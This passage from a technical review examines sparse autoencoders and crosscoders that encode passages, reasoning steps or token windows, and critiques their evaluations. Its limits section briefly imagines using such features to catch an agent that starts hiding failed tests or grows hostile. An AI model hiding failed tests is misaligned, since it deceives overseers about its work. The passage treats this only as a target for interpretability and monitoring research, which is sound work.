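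The feature directions of a Cross-Chunk SAE add up to a prediction about the neighbouring passage. They therefore don't decompose the input activation, and the SAE is no longer an autoencoder.

### How much neighbours have in common

Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in its own averages. Predicting the neighbour is much harder, so the researchers also trained an ordinary dense network to do it, as a reference. The dense network explained 68% of the variance, and the Cross-Chunk SAE came close. The paper reports scores as a share of the dense network's score, which is reasonable for judging how much performance is lost to sparsity but doesn't show the third of the variance that neither network predicts.

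Even so, 68% is high for a passage that the network never receives as input. The Pile mixes computer code, scientific papers, web pages and books, and a good part of the 68% probably comes from recognising which of these a passage belongs to.

In the Joint-Chunk results, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1.5 reduced the variance explained in the SAE's own passage from 0.926 to 0.897, as expected. Oddly, it also slightly reduced the variance explained in the neighbour, from 0.670 to 0.662, even though the neighbour now had most of the weight. The SAE was already within 1% of the dense reference at the lowest setting, so it had little room to improve.

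### A census of random features

To find out what the dictionaries had learned, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each. For each feature, they gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts from different documents that strongly activated it, without identifying the SAE it came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six texts shared a concept or function and no fixed phrase, name or punctuation pattern was enough to explain the activations.

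The test was passed by 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. With 1,000 features, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Averaging seems to double the share of broad features, while steadiness between adjacent tokens adds nothing by this measure. Some of the Mean-Chunk features that failed, almost two-thirds of the total, may come from short passages, because averaging removes less of their wording and the loss gives a 32-token passage the same weight as a 512-token one.

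*Latent Terms* gives a reason for caution about the token-level figure. It uses ordinary TopK SAEs that encode single tokens, yet a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro, classed more than half of their features as broad topics and about a third as tied to particular words. The percentages aren't comparable because the two rubrics differ. The language model was also different. It was trained for document search, so its activations may already favour topics over wording. The share of high-level features therefore depends on more than the size of the window.

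A separate test measures how well a written description of a feature matches the passages where the feature fires. The judge treated each 128-token passage as one unit, and the instructions for writing the descriptions ruled out looking for a trigger word. This reverses the bias in Der and colleagues' comparison, where token-level features got descriptions about tokens. A token-level feature that responds to one phrase about breach of contract needs a description that fits the whole surrounding passage, and there may be no such description.

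### Searching with sparse codes

If a code represents what a passage is about, two passages from the same document should have similar codes. The researchers gave each SAE a query passage and 749 candidates of equal length, only one of which came from the same document. They ranked the candidates by the cosine similarity between their codes and the query's. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs, and 0.7% for random guessing.

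To stop the SAEs from matching words, the researchers required that query and partner share at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. In one example, both passages concern volcanic activity but share no content words. The limit may be too loose when one passage is much shorter than the other. If a 32-token query has 25 different words, and all of them occur among the 250 different words of a 512-token partner, the overlap is 25/250 = 0.1 and the pair still qualifies. A stricter test would limit the share of the shorter passage's words that appear in the longer one.

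The task is also close to what Cross-Chunk learned in training, just as the source-question test was close to the Temporal SAE's loss. Two passages can also share a document's layout or language without sharing a subject.

The method of ranking matters as well. *Latent Terms* treats SAE features as words and ranks documents with BM25, a classic formula from search engines. A document $d$ gets this score for a query $q$:

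$$\sum_j w_j(q)\;\log\frac{N - n_j + 0.5}{n_j + 0.5}\;\cdot\;\frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1+1)}{w_j(d) + k_1 K_d}$$

Here $w_j$ is the square root of feature *j*'s summed strength, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_j$ is the number in which the feature fires. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeated firing can add, and $K_d$ corrects for length. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a feature that fires in 10 of them has a weight of 4.5, and one that fires in 400 has a weight of 0.4.

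In *Latent Terms*, BM25 worked well on token-level codes but a plain dot product did not, because a few features fired almost everywhere, much as the word "the" appears in almost every text, and only BM25 discounted them. Cosine similarity doesn't discount such features either, and *Beyond Token Scale* reports a similar imbalance in its own token-level SAE. It measures how evenly the total activation is spread over the features in use, with 100% meaning equal shares. Cross-Chunk reached 32.5%, more than five times the BatchTopK figure. The gap between 77.0% and 64.1% may therefore partly reflect that ranking by cosine similarity suits Cross-Chunk codes, and repeating the test with BM25 to check this would take little compute.

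Search also depends on the language model. The table gives the average score of *Latent Terms* on a standard set of 15 search tasks, where higher is better and BM25 on ordinary words scores 0.419:

| Model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no search training | – | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

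Features from a model without search training did far worse than plain word matching. Features from models trained for search did about as well as those models' own scoring, and clearly better in the case of Contriever. Qwen3.5-9B-Base is far stronger than BERT but also lacks search training, so its success at pairing passages may not extend to the usual search task of finding a document that answers a question.

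Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, added the search training. They kept a public token-level SAE fixed, took each feature's maximum over the text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, a text had a few thousand active features, too many for a fast index. After training, keeping only the 100 strongest features of each document lowered the search score by just 2%, compared with more than 6% for a similar system that uses the model's vocabulary instead of SAE features. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way up the model. A chunk-level SAE already has only about 128 active features per passage, so it is a natural starting point for the same kind of training.

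### Sorting papers from later years

A second test of subject matter used scientific papers from eight fields, such as economics and physics. The researchers trained a probe on each SAE's codes and tested it on papers from 2023 or later. Cross-Chunk had the highest accuracy, at 82.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, so its training data may include some of these papers.

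A comparison without a trained probe shows where the gain comes from. For each paper, the researchers looked up the ten papers with the most similar codes, after compressing every code to 50 dimensions:

| SAE | Similar papers from the same field | Later papers whose neighbours gave the right field |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
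| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk did no better than the token-level SAEs, so encoding a longer span did not help by itself. The improvement appears only when the SAE has to predict the neighbouring passage, and it varies by subject. In quantitative biology it was almost ten points over the best other method, but the token-level SAEs were still best in economics and mathematics.

### Backtracking without "wait"

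A passage's subject is the easiest lasting property to find. The hardest test in *Beyond Token Scale* concerns what happens in a passage, such as backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. People often mark backtracking with "wait" or "actually", and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) had found that many supposed reasoning features respond to such cue words.

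The test covers five relations: backtracking, planning, causal mechanism, reasoning from an assumption, and induction from examples. For each relation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words, with the relation spread over several sentences. The researchers used 400 of these to choose the feature in each SAE that fired most selectively on the relation, compared with the other relations and with ordinary Pile text. They set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A passage counted as detected if the feature's maximum activation over tokens or chunks passed the cutoff.

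With the features and cutoffs fixed, DeepSeek wrote two new versions of each of the remaining 100 passages:

- The cue-free version keeps the relation and the broad topic but has new characters and sentences and none of the cue words. A hiker might find a bridge washed out, return to the fork and take the ridge path, with no "wait" anywhere.
- The cue-only version keeps the topic, the setting and certain cue words but removes the reasoning. The hiker might wait at the bridge for a friend.

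The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while both token-level features detected under 5%. The cutoff lets up to 5% of ordinary documents through, so the token-level features did no better on these passages than on random text. The Mean-Chunk feature also mostly stayed off when only the cue words were present. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate over the five relations on the unaltered passages, but its features did poorly once the usual words were missing.

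The researchers combine the two versions into one score, the average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A feature that never fires gets 50%, and one that fires only on the cue words gets 0%. Averaged over all five relations, BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and Joint-Chunk SAEs with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5 scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The Joint-Chunk SAEs are clearly better, but their averages are much closer to the 50% that a silent feature gets than one would expect from the backtracking result.

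The test is also harder on the token-level SAEs by design. Besides the standard cue words, DeepSeek had to remove the words that had activated the chosen BatchTopK and Temporal features from the cue-free passages and add them to the cue-only passages. Nobody did the equivalent for the Mean-Chunk feature. That feature has no single trigger word, but it may depend on a group of words about obstacles and returning. Deleting words and measuring the feature's strength could identify such a group. The paper acknowledges that the test is anchored to the baselines and defends it as a model of real searches, where the cue may be absent. The result therefore shows that the *selected* token-level features relied on words. Another feature in the same dictionary, or a probe over several of them, might still detect backtracking.

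A token-level feature has hundreds of chances to pass the cutoff in each document, while a chunk-level feature has only a few. To rule out this difference as the explanation for the results, the researchers averaged the token codes over 128-token chunks and set new cutoffs. BatchTopK's detection rate for unaltered backtracking passages then fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection rate for cue-only passages rose by 24 points. The Temporal SAE's rates changed by at most five points, far too little to close a gap of more than 60.

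These are also stories about people who change their plans, written by one model and read by another. A feature that fires on backtracking in a story may not fire when a model revises its own plan during a task.

### Steering

For steering, the researchers added a feature's direction at every token while Qwen read a prompt and wrote up to 32 new tokens. They did this for 1,000 features per SAE at several strengths. The judge rated how far the text moved towards the feature's description, $C$, and how well it stayed coherent, $H$, both from 0 to 100. The score was

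$$C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

Unchanged text gets $C = 50$ and $H = 100$, for a score of 50. Mean-Chunk had the highest average score. That fits its training, because steering at every token also shifts the passage's average activation.

The score penalises damaged text only lightly. Unusable text ($H = 0$) that is full of the concept ($C = 100$) gets 70, almost as much as fluent text that clearly moves towards the concept (75). The researchers also kept only the best strength for each feature, so random variation in the judge's ratings pushes the averages above 50 even when steering does nothing. This inflates the scores of all the SAEs, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the size of their scores. The same family of models wrote the reasoning passages and judged both the features and the steering. Der and colleagues' experience with two Claude judges suggests that another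 judge could change the size of these gaps considerably.

### Passages read in isolation

In most of the comparisons, the token-level SAEs encode each token and then average the codes, which can lose a topic at every token, while the chunk-level SAEs average first. These comparisons therefore mix the effects of the new dictionary and the pooling order. Feeding passage averages to the token-level SAE would help separate them. The token-level SAEs also have an advantage, because their averaged code for a 128-token passage can have up to about 16,000 active features, compared with about 128 for a chunk-level code.

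A more practical limit is that the SAEs learned from passages the model read in isolation, with at most 512 tokens of context. In an agent's transcript, a message such as "I'll use the other method" means little alone, but after 20,000 tokens of context its activations may represent which method the agent gave up and why. It is an open question whether these dictionaries have features for such activations.

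Cross-Chunk's prediction target also makes it tend to miss properties that neighbouring passages don't share. By the $\rho^2$ rule, the SAE can explain 81% of the variance in a property whose correlation between neighbours is 0.9, but only 9% if the correlation is 0.3. It could therefore learn a feature for a strategy that an agent follows throughout, but a feature for the moment when the agent starts to hide failed tests would mostly add error.

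The SAE captures trends even less well, because the same encoder and decoder predict both the next passage and the previous one, with no input indicating which. If an assistant's hostility rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three passages, the middle passage has one neighbour at 1 and another at 3. The best single prediction for both is 2, as it would be if the hostility had stayed at 2 throughout.

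## Dictionaries of reasoning steps

A passage of fixed length can end in the middle of an argument. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, a more natural unit is the step, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. With one short code per step, someone could read a long solution as a list of steps.

### Where a step ends

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers split the text into steps at every blank line, but this works badly when a model uses single line breaks or few breaks at all. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definition of a step varies with the model, the problem and the research goal. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also splits at blank lines, but says there is little direct evidence for any rule for dividing text into steps.

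*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts at the tokens where the model was least confident, about 2% of the total. In maths solutions, only 2.7% of these tokens were line breaks, while 21% were inside mathematical expressions. However, low confidence shows where a solution could have gone another way, which may not be where a thought ends. *StepWiser* (2025) defines a step by its purpose, so a new step begins when the text moves from solving to checking. Applying that rule requires a language model. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a model decides at each sentence end or line break whether the step is over.

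Suppose Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, pays with 20 dollars and wants to know her change. A model might write:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. Her change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars.
3. Check: 12 + 8 = 20, which matches.
4. The answer is 8.

Cutting after "4 × 3" would leave "= 12 dollars" as a step that contains no decision. If a missing line break merged the subtraction and the check into one step, a single code would have to describe both, and the label "checking" would fit only half the text.

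### Coding only what a step adds

All four steps are about pens and money, so averaging the activations within each step would represent that subject four times. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* by giving the earlier text to both the encoder and the decoder.

The encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier text $C_k$ and then the current step $s_k$. A sparse layer turns its last hidden state $h_k$ into a code:

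$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_k + b)$$

The decoder is another language model. It receives $C_k$ and $z_k$, and writes out the step one token at a time. For a step with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, z_k, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) + \lambda \sum_j z_{k,j}$$

The left-hand term is small when the decoder gives the actual tokens a high probability. The right-hand term penalises everything in the code, but the decoder can use the earlier text without penalty, so training discourages repeating that text in the code. Training also adds a little noise to the code, because otherwise a single number with enough decimal places could store a whole sentence.

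| Step | Available from the earlier text | What the code should add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pens, 3 dollars each | Multiply quantity by price |
| 2 | 20 dollars paid, 12 dollars spent | Subtract the cost from the payment |
| 3 | 12, 8 and 20 | Check by adding back |
| 4 | The result, 8 | Stop and give the answer |

The code shouldn't need to include the numbers, because the decoder can copy or calculate them. If the decoder already gives a token probability $p$, the code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to specify it. If the decoder gives "8" a probability of 0.99 in step 2, the code needs only about 0.01 bits for it. If checking is as likely as answering immediately after step 2, that choice takes one bit. If the model had mistakenly written "9" and the decoder gave that a probability of 0.001, the mistake would take about 10 bits. Errors may therefore stand out in the code if the decoder is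 good at arithmetic.

The wording of a step is also new information. "Her change is" and "She gets back" introduce the same subtraction, but the decoder has to reproduce the exact words, so the code has to represent the phrasing as well as the reasoning. A Cross-Chunk code, by contrast, gains nothing from representing wording that the neighbouring passage doesn't share.

### What the codes predict

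Yang and colleagues built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B and trained them on maths solutions and code. They then trained small three-layer networks as probes for four properties of a step: whether it is correct, whether it follows logically from the earlier text, its length and its first token. For comparison, they probed token-level SAE codes, using either the step's last token or a transformer that combined all its tokens.

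The table covers GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. The perplexity of 4.1 in the last column means the probe's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

| Input to the probe | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logic, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple statistics) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
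| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 | 103.5 |
| Token-level SAE, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step code, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step code, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen hidden state before the sparse layer | 72.3% | 74.5% | 70.4% | 22.7 | 16.8 |

The largest gains are for length and the first token, but these are the least informative results. The labels describe text that the decoder generated from the code, so a code that controls the text will predict its length and first token. The more interesting gains, for correctness and logic, are moderate, and the token-level SAE did slightly better on correctness in MATH-500.

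The bottom row gives reason to doubt the comparisons. The sparse code is computed from the hidden state, so it can't contain anything the hidden state lacks. A three-layer probe on the hidden state could in principle have learned the sparse layer, yet its length error was ten times larger than with the sparse code. The scores evidently depend on how easily a probe can find the information, which may also have affected the results for the token-level codes.

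The codes are also not very sparse. The penalty limits their total strength rather than the number of active features. An average step activates 29% of the features in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version. The dictionaries are as wide as the models' hidden states, so this is roughly 260 and 320 features per step, more than twice the 128 that Der and colleagues used for a whole turn.

### Does the code describe the model?

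Yang and colleagues' autoencoder reconstructs text, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs a fixed model's activations. Its encoder and decoder start from the weights of Qwen or Llama, but training can change those weights, so the original model may not compute anything like the code. The training solutions also came from sources other than the original model, including GPT-4 and collections of exam and olympiad problems. The code therefore describes how the autoencoder encodes a step, but is weak evidence of how the original model would have produced it.

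The encoder reads the finished step, including its result, so the probe could be judging correctness from the completed step. The probe's results therefore don't establish the paper's claim that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. Testing that claim would require a probe on the original model's activations from just before the step.

The probe has some practical value for grading answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and weighted each answer's vote by the probe's prediction of its correctness. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama and from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen. They also used the Qwen version of the probe to grade solutions by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy rose by one problem out of 30 on a 2024 maths competition and did not change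 on the 2025 one.

The researchers decoded codes from one problem in the context of another to check that the codes leave out the earlier text. Language models rated the results between 4.9 and 5 out of 5 for not repeating the first problem's background. But these judges were instructed to give high scores even to nonsense if it repeated none of that background, so a decoder that ignored the code would also pass. A better test would be to decode the code for Mia's subtraction in a problem where someone spends 21 dollars and pays with 30. If the code means "subtract the cost from the payment", the decoder should write 30 − 21 = 9.

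### Reflection and backtracking

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on activations from the same model that wrote the reasoning. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 500 maths problems and split its answers into steps at line-break tokens. They used the activation at each of these tokens to represent the whole step, and the SAE reconstructs these activations with a dictionary of 2,048 features.

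This choice of activation comes from *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025), which says that it sums up the step and also determines the first token of the next one. It may therefore describe either step. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) moved activations from Gemma 2 9B into a nearly blank prompt and let the model continue. The continuation's average similarity to the upcoming paragraph's topic was 0.12 when the activations came from tokens before the blank line, 0.48 when they came from the blank line and 0.65 when they came from after it. These were ordinary paragraphs, but a feature found at a line break in a solution could likewise describe the next step.

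GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking or other, and Zhang and colleagues found the strongest features for each label. In a two-dimensional plot, the directions for reflection and backtracking formed compact, partly overlapping groups, while those for other steps were scattered. The researchers needed the labels to identify reflection and backtracking, although the SAE had learned its features without them.

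For steering, they averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction $w$ of length one and edited the activation $h$ at the end of each step:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w \cdot h)$$

(The paper's general formula has a minus sign, but its examples and results fit a plus.) If the activation has a component of 2 along $w$, setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes it and setting $\alpha$ to 1 doubles it to 4. The number of reflection steps on problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, changed as follows:

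| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same direction also worked on science and logic questions. Zhang and colleagues then searched for features that made the model's next-token predictions more certain, without specifying a behaviour in advance. Steering with these "confidence" features cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem out of 30.

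The main steering experiments edited the model's final layer, whose output at each position is used only to compute probabilities for the next token. The edit could therefore affect the reasoning only through the first token of the next step. Steering with the confidence features made "Wait" and "Alternatively" less common at the start of steps. The reasoning also changed, but it may have changed only because the model wrote "Wait" less often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* points out that steering a feature that merely detects a cue word can also change how often the word appears.

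Chen and colleagues tried directly lowering the probability of such words on the same model, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 76.6%. They got 78.0% by steering at an earlier layer. Counting reflection steps under a similar penalty would show how much the SAE features add.

The labels also depend heavily on cue words. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with a simple keyword list on more than 85% of steps, which they took as a sign of reliable labels. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) generated ten new continuations from each of 541 places where keywords marked reflection or a change of approach in the same model's reasoning. The behaviour did not reliably return at 93.3% of these places, and on average only about one continuation in six showed it. The original steps may still have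 been real reflection, but whether the model would reflect was usually still undetermined before it wrote the first word of the step.

### Small dictionaries of sentences

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged the activations over each sentence instead of using only its last token. They trained SAEs on about 430,000 sentences from each of nine reasoning models. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with three active per sentence, so the features had to represent broad categories. When they retrained one 15-feature SAE from different random starting points, 93.3% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% reported for large SAEs.

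A person also labelled the 15 features from example sentences, and 14 of these labels fully or partly matched the language model's. In the partial matches, the person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model named a function, such as applying known formulas. Both descriptions fit the same sentences, so the examples alone don't establish that a feature represents a kind of reasoning.

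Venhoff and colleagues then used the features to steer each model's base version, the model before its reasoning training. Wherever the two versions predicted different next tokens, the SAE assigned the reasoning model's activation to a category, and a separately trained vector steered the base model towards that category. On three maths tests, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two versions for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. When the researchers chose categories at random for two of the reinforcement-learning models, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

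The categories therefore carry useful information about what the reasoning model does next. But they may work partly as hints about the next word, because the vectors were trained to predict the reasoning model's next token. The SAE also reads a single token at this stage, instead of the sentence average it was trained on.

### A causal graph of concepts

A list of step codes doesn't show how one step leads to another. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, try to add these connections by drawing arrows between features. They used GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, and 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. For each dataset, they averaged the activations over each question and trained an SAE with 256 features, 13 of them active per question. They then took the 64 most common features and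 fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts each feature's strength from the others:

$$C \approx CW$$

Each row of $C$ holds the feature strengths for one question, and each nonzero entry of $W$ is an arrow in a graph. A penalty discourages loops. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

To test a graph, Meherab and colleagues set one feature to zero and used $CW$ to calculate how much the features it points to would change. They never ran GPT-2 with the feature removed. If a feature has strength 2 and an arrow of weight 0.5, removing it lowers the prediction for the other feature by 1, whatever GPT-2 would do. Features with many outgoing arrows had on average 5.7 times the effect of random ones, but a high ratio was almost inevitable because random features often had no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect.

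The method also has no separate reasoning steps to connect, despite the paper's title, because it uses one averaged vector per question. An arrow between two features means that they tend to vary together across questions, and it can't show which feature came first. A version for written reasoning could compute a code for each step, remove a feature from the model's activations during one step, and then measure the features of the next step.

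## Reading a window of tokens in order, and comparing the variants

Meherab and colleagues build their concept graphs from one average per question, which discards order. As with pooled codes, an agent that runs its tests and then edits the code may be hard to tell from one that edits first. A dictionary with separate weights for each position in a window of tokens can represent the order directly.

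### How much order survives in an average

Averaging does not remove order completely, because each activation also reflects the text before it, so swapping two events changes the activations.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for "running tests" and one for "editing code". The activation at the later event also contains a trace of the earlier one, at strength 0.2.

| Order of events | Earlier activation | Later activation | Average |
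|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then edit | (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Edit, then test | (0, 1) | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.6) |

The two averages differ by 0.14, or 18% of their length. An SAE that ignores the order and returns (0.55, 0.55) for both has a squared error of 0.005, less than 1% of the average's squared length. A feature for the order would therefore barely reduce the loss.

Placing the activations end to end gives the vector (1, 0, 0.2, 1) for one order and (0, 1, 1, 0.2) for the other. The distance between these vectors is 1.81, or 127% of the length of each, so a dictionary trained on them would have a large error if it ignored the order.

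If the language model had a strong direction for "editing after a test", even a token-level SAE could find it. A window helps most when the model represents the individual events clearly but their order only weakly.

### Dictionary entries that last

Research on sound had a similar problem. Smith and Lewicki point out in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters* that cutting a recording into fixed blocks can split a sound across two blocks. The dictionary also needs several copies of the same sound, one for each place it can occur within a block.

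Their dictionary instead consists of short waveforms, called kernels, that can start at any moment:

$$x(t) = \sum_m \sum_i s_i^m\, \phi_m(t - \tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $\phi_m$ is a kernel, $\tau_i^m$ is the start time of its $i$th copy, $s_i^m$ is that copy's strength, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. This approach is called convolutional sparse coding. To encode a recording, the algorithm finds the kernel and start time that match it best, subtracts that copy, and repeats on what remains.

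Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on recorded speech. The kernels all started at the same length, and training could lengthen or shorten each one. They developed a sharp start and a gradual decay, and 25 of them closely matched filters measured in the auditory nerves of cats. Reversing a kernel in time doesn't change its average, so a dictionary of averages couldn't have distinguished a sharp start from a sharp end.

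The persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues designed is a simple dictionary of this kind. Writing out its memory in full gives

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j \sum_{\delta \ge 0} (1-\lambda_j)\lambda_j^{\delta}\; a_j^{(t-\delta)}\, d_j$$

so each firing of feature $j$ adds a kernel with a sharp start and a gradual decay. However, the kernel has the same direction $d_j$ throughout. It can represent "tests, fading out", but not "tests, then edits", for which the direction has to change partway through.

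### Crosscoders over positions

*Sparse crosscoders* provide a way to learn a separate direction for each position. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them to give several layers of a language model one shared code. *Crosscoding Through Time*, listed in the programme of the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, extends the idea to positions in a text and calls the result a temporal crosscoder. If we replace layers with positions in the original formulas, a window of $w$ tokens has the code

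$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{w} W_{\text{enc}}^{p}\, x_p + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds each activation from it with that position's own weights:

$$\hat{x}_p = W_{\text{dec}}^{p} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{p}$$

In the earlier example, a feature for "test, then edit" could use (1, 0) at the earlier position and (0, 1) at the later one. It would score 1 + 1 = 2 for that order and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for the reverse.

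An SAE trained on window averages is a special case. If every position has the same weights, the encoder receives only the sum of the activations, and the decoder returns one vector $\hat{x}$ for all of them. The error is then

$$\sum_{p=1}^{w} \|x_p - \hat{x}\|^2 = w\,\|\bar{x} - \hat{x}\|^2 + \sum_{p=1}^{w} \|x_p - \bar{x}\|^2$$

The right-hand sum doesn't depend on the dictionary, so training can only improve the reconstruction of the average. Separate weights are useful when a feature's direction changes between positions. For a lasting feature such as "legal text", a crosscoder would learn nearly the same direction once for each of the $w$ positions.

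Each feature is also tied to fixed positions in the window. In non-overlapping five-token windows, two single-token events can occur in a given order in 10 placements, and each placement may need its own feature. If a new window starts at every token, the number falls to four, one for each possible gap between the events. An agent's test and edit may be hundreds of tokens apart, too far for a short window to contain both. The encoder also just adds up evidence, so an unusually strong "test" signal of 2 with no edit gets the same score as the complete sequence.

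### What a longer window costs

For a model with 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the encoder and decoder together have 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 75 million. A crosscoder needs this many for every position:

| Window | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 75 million |
| 5 tokens | 377 million |
| 15 tokens | 1.1 billion |
| 351 tokens | 26 billion |

With a 15-token window, the crosscoder is about as large as Temporal Feature Analysis. With a 351-token window, the length of the car-safety outline that Der and colleagues encoded, it has about ten times as many weights as Gemma 2 2B.

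Computation grows more slowly than memory. If the windows don't overlap, a five-token crosscoder does about as much arithmetic as a token-level SAE encoding the same five tokens separately. Starting a new window at every token multiplies the arithmetic by five.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar trade-off across the layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, crosscoders had a much lower loss than separate SAEs for each layer, but at large compute budgets they needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. When the researchers limited each feature to a few neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily with the number of layers, and no number was clearly best. This result may not carry over to tokens, but it is a reason to test several window lengths rather than assume there is a natural one.

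### TempBench

*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks for testing whether dictionaries capture structure over time. According to the abstract, temporal crosscoders did better than conventional and temporal alternatives in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones. No other design led in as many settings.

Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. If these are relative gains, the 40% improvement could mean a rise in the detection rate from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. For backtracking, the abstract compares temporal crosscoders only with conventional SAEs, so these figures don't show an advantage over the other methods that handle longer spans.

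They also don't show that order is responsible. A window contains more evidence than a single token, and an average over the same window might detect backtracking equally well. Training another crosscoder on windows with shuffled positions would help separate the two explanations. If detection stayed the same, the gain would come from reading more tokens.

Cue words are another possible explanation, because a window containing "wait" and the words around it may be easier to recognise than "wait" alone. The rewritten passages in *Beyond Token Scale*, which keep the backtracking but remove the usual cue words, would test this.

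Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, show why inducing backtracking is also hard to measure. They trained a crosscoder that covers one token position at a time in two models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base version. They estimated how each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait" as the next token, and examined the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

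Strengthening the features that raised the probability often made the model write "wait" over and over. A test that counted the word would treat this as successful backtracking. Some of the most interesting changes came from features that *lowered* the probability, including ones that made the model start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. One feature from each extreme illustrates the difference on 100 maths problems, of which the unmodified model had solved 81:

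| Feature strengthened | Problems solved | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability of "wait" | 84 | +28% |
| Raises the probability of "wait" | 61 | +45% |

The difference between 81 and 84 could easily be chance. The fall to 61 is much larger, so strengthening a feature that promotes "wait" does not necessarily improve the reasoning. Anyone who claims to induce backtracking should therefore report whether the model changed its approach and whether its answers remained correct.

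### Errors for different targets

Reconstruction error is a poor basis for ranking these methods because they reconstruct different things, and a method can do well on one target and badly on another.

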